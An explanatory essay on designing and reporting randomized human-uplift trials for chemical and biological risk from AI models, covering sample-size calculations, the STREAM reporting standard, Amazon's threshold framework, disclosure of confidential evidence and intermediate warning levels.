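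Elicitation applies to the people in a trial as well as to the model. Researchers who had run such trials told McCaslin and colleagues that participants often use AI less than expected, while some rely on it so heavily that they forget they can also search the internet. Training helps, but if only the group with the model receives it, those participants may also learn some biology from the lessons. Human experts who set the comparison score for a question set also need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard, because the model will look more dangerous than it is if they make little effort.

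*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the same version of a model throughout a trial. In its laboratory trial, Active Site instead gave participants newer models as companies released them. This kept the trial more up to date but made it harder to say which model had produced the result.

### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose a proportion p₁ of people succeed without a model and p₂ succeed with it. A standard approximation for the size of each group is

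people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. If the trial needs to tell 10% from 20%, the terms in the square brackets are 0.09 and 0.16, which sum to 0.25. Dividing by 0.01 gives 25, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 196 people per group.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
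|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,930 | 4,850 |
| 1% | 5% | 282 | 466 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 | 325 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 130 |
| 10% | 50% | 17 | 28 |

In three of these rows, the number of people needed to detect a fivefold uplift ranges from 17 to almost 3,000, depending on what share of people would succeed without the model. A laboratory planning such a test therefore also has to estimate that share.

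Two Anthropic trials that Vaccaro and colleagues list had only eight and ten people per group, respectively. With ten, the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to about 61%, but the real chance is lower because the approximation is poor for small groups. Fisher's exact test, a common method for small samples, is stricter. For the difference to be statistically significant, five of the ten people with the model must succeed if nobody succeeds without it, and seven must succeed if one person does. A trial of this size would detect a true doubling from 10% to 20% only about 1% of the time. If all ten people with the model fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

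The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees covered several fields besides biology and had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, is large enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 31%.

Giving partial credit reduces the number of participants a trial needs. A trial that compares average scores needs about 63 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. But a higher average score on a plan or procedure is weaker evidence of danger than an increase in the number of people who complete the task.

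Researchers disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which makes false alarms rarer. With 196 people per group, that stricter level would cut the chance of detecting the doubling from 80% to 50%. The stricter level suits a study claiming that AI makes people better at their jobs. High power is more important in a test meant to rule out a danger, because a company can later remove an unnecessary filter but cannot reverse an attack.

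A company that claims its model gives no serious uplift should test that claim directly. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. If 10% of people succeed with or without the model, about 110 people per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of ten percentage points. Ruling out such a rise is a much stronger basis for a release than finding no significant difference.

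*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects fixed rules about statistical power for studies that aim to describe how people work with AI. It suggests at least 100 people using a model as a reasonable starting point for detecting a kind of success that occurs about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of containing no such success, and reducing that chance to 5% would take 299 people. Detailed observation can explain why people fail, but large groups are still needed when the danger comes from a rare person who succeeds.

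### Deciding what an unclear result means

Graders who know which participants had access to a model may unintentionally give them higher or lower marks. Blind grading removes most of this bias, although a grader may still recognise a chatbot's style. McCaslin and colleagues also want laboratories to report how many people graded each answer, how often they disagreed and how they settled disagreements.

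The laboratory then needs a rule for turning the marks into a decision, including when the results are inconclusive, as they often are. When Anthropic strengthened Claude Opus 4's protections in 2025, it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe.

A laboratory can write this into a rule by using the upper end of the margin of error instead of the average. For example, it could add protections unless it can rule out a rise of 20 percentage points in the success rate. Suppose a trial has ten people per group, and one succeeds without the model and two succeed with it. The observed rise is ten points, but the margin of error runs from roughly −21 to +41, so the laboratory adds the protections. With 196 people per group and the same success rates, the margin runs from about 3 to 17, and the laboratory can release the model without them. This rule gives a company a reason to run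 a larger trial, whereas a rule based only on the average could let it clear a dangerous model through a lucky result in a small trial.

If a release depends on safeguards, the laboratory has to test the model with and without them. The version with safeguards can be the more capable one. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. They also want laboratories that test safeguards to report how hard they tried to get past them, for example in hours of work.

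### What STREAM asks a laboratory to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and its first version covers automated chemical and biological evaluations.

| Part of the report | What the laboratory should disclose |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The attacker and ability in question, the scores that would count for or against danger, and a sample question with sensitive parts removed |
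| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, who wrote and checked the answers, and how reliable the grading was |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and the effect of changing the set-up |
| Baseline | Who the human experts were, what they scored and how long they had, or why there is no human score |
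| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, the time staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements |

A report receives full credit, half credit or none on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues believe that outsiders can properly scrutinise a report only if it receives full credit on all of them.

No company had met that standard in the spring of 2025, before STREAM existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 23 criteria. Sixteen of the criteria were each partly met by at least one report, but no report met any of the other seven. None of the companies had specified what results would have proved its conclusion wrong. That disclosure would do the most to stop a company from moving its limit.

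The comparison also shows how a small omission can change what readers conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. But it had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind left out human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding them shows that the model beat experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test.

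STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM also doesn't fully cover human trials, though an appendix gives preliminary advice on them, such as disclosing how the organisers chose the task, what training participants received in using AI and whether the safeguards were on. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cover much of what is missing. They address both the design and the reporting of a trial, and they require researchers to state which people, tasks and models their findings apply to.

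### A framework that Amazon has tried

The threshold exceedance framework, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, goes further than a reporting standard because it includes a rule for deciding whether a model has given "material uplift". Experts score attack plans written with and without the model on several measures. On at least one measure, the model must produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one they have already written.

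The framework sets limits on participants' prior knowledge, which makes clear who the results apply to. The biology limits exclude both complete beginners and trained specialists. The nuclear part has no minimum, and participants may have taken up to two courses in nuclear science.

Amazon tried the framework on a frontier model before release. It invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Gupta and colleagues give the final number of participants as 527, though the group sizes they list add up to 531. Each plan's score was based on four to six blinded ratings, with an extra expert brought in when the others disagreed strongly.

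The model gave no material uplift in biology, although experts rated 19% of the biology plans written with its help as showing expert-level instruction. It did give material uplift in the radiological part of the study. Amazon acted on this result, which is the purpose of a testing programme. It changed the model's training and content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

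The biology result is less reassuring than the size of the study suggests. The comparison of plans written from scratch involved 49 people with the model and 90 without. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about half a standard deviation, if they make only one comparison. Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, for example, the smallest difference they could detect with the same probability would rise to about 0.7 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks, and recommend publishing the results with and without it.

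Requiring both kinds of uplift makes the threshold even harder to meet. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each kind and the detections are independent, it will detect both only 64% of the time. Gupta and colleagues want to be confident that any uplift they report is real, but an attacker needs only one kind of help. In at least one part of the study, the two effects were significant but went in opposite directions, which the rule would not count as material uplift. A safer rule would require protections if either effect crossed its threshold, and keep the stricter test for deciding whether the finding is firmly established.

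### How much can a laboratory publish?

A detailed account of a weapons test could help an attacker, and it could also spoil the test, since later models might learn the answers from it. But much of what readers need is harmless to publish, including group sizes, margins of error, the baseline, the thresholds and how closely graders agreed.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that the laboratory show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. A laboratory that does this loses no marks under STREAM for leaving the details out of the report.

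Having an outside reviewer examine the confidential evidence is the best available compromise, but its value depends on what the reviewer is allowed to say. A statement that the company described its method adequately is weaker than a verdict on whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. For that verdict to be useful, the reviewer would also need to state how much of the data they saw, whether the company answered follow-up questions, and how confident they are. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about automated AI research, which shows that a company can allow such verdicts without releasing its confidential evidence.

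Secrecy can also hide that a study took place. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, because of security or commercial concerns. If companies publish reassuring trials and keep alarming ones private, the public record will be misleading even if every published trial is sound. A secure register could prevent this if the institute running it published the number of trials and their dates. Outsiders could then see whether a company had stopped running trials, without learning about the tasks.

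### Slow trials and fast releases

A large laboratory trial takes months, while a company may release a new model every few weeks. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 per person. At that rate, a trial with two groups of 196 people would cost about $4.9 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because much of a trial's cost doesn't depend on its size.

Companies could save money by sharing a comparison group. Three separate trials with 196 people per group would need 1,176 participants, whereas a joint trial of three models with one comparison group would need 784. A joint trial would also test every model on the same task, which separate company trials have not done.

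Even so, nobody can run a trial like this for every release. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a minor version's uplift from its scores on automated tests, and saving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a limit. There isn't yet enough evidence to make such predictions. Of the nine public evaluations they list of people using language models for harmful tasks, only one has public data. The tasks also differ between evaluations, and a forecast would need several trials of the same task. Until then, a programme can use automated scores to help decide which model to test next, but not as a substitute for the trial.

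Another answer is to run trials only for models that advance the frontier, which is the basis for Anthropic's exemption of models that don't. This is reasonable if the company defines an advance by biological ability and measures it from the last model that had a trial. Suppose it requires a new trial after a gain of ten points on a set of biology tests, and each release gains four. The company would never run another trial if it compared each model with the one before, but it would run one for the third release if it compared each model with the last one it tested with people.

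The rule also needs a time limit, because the tests may saturate and people may get better at using models that haven't changed. METR's proposal to run large trials about twice a year would provide one. Developers of open-weight models should finish the trial before release.

### Warning levels below the threshold

Thresholds such as CB-2 describe an ability that nobody can safely test from start to finish. A laboratory needs evidence about nearly the whole route to a weapon to show that a model has crossed one, but it can argue that the model hasn't by pointing to a single step where it still fails. An honest company will therefore tend to conclude that its model is below the threshold. SecureBio expects dangerous ability to appear gradually, which makes a single threshold even harder to apply.

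Intermediate warning levels would let a laboratory act on partial evidence. It would keep the main threshold and add earlier triggers based on trial measurements, such as how much faster people finish a harmless task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model. The laboratory would decide in advance how to respond to each trigger. For example, it might increase monitoring if the model saved people a lot of time. If non-specialists using the model matched specialists, it might restrict access to vetted users until an outside group had reviewed the evidence.

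A warning level would have suited Anthropic's Mythos models. The company judged them to be below CB-2 but gave them the wider biology restrictions that its policy calls for at that level. That was cautious, but the company could have decided otherwise. With a warning level, outsiders would have known beforehand which results required the restrictions.

More triggers produce more false alarms. If a laboratory checks five independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Early responses should therefore be easy to carry out and reverse, such as a repeat test or a temporary limit on access. As with any threshold, a laboratory could also keep redefining its trigger levels as its models reached them. It should register the levels with an outside body and explain any change before testing the next model.
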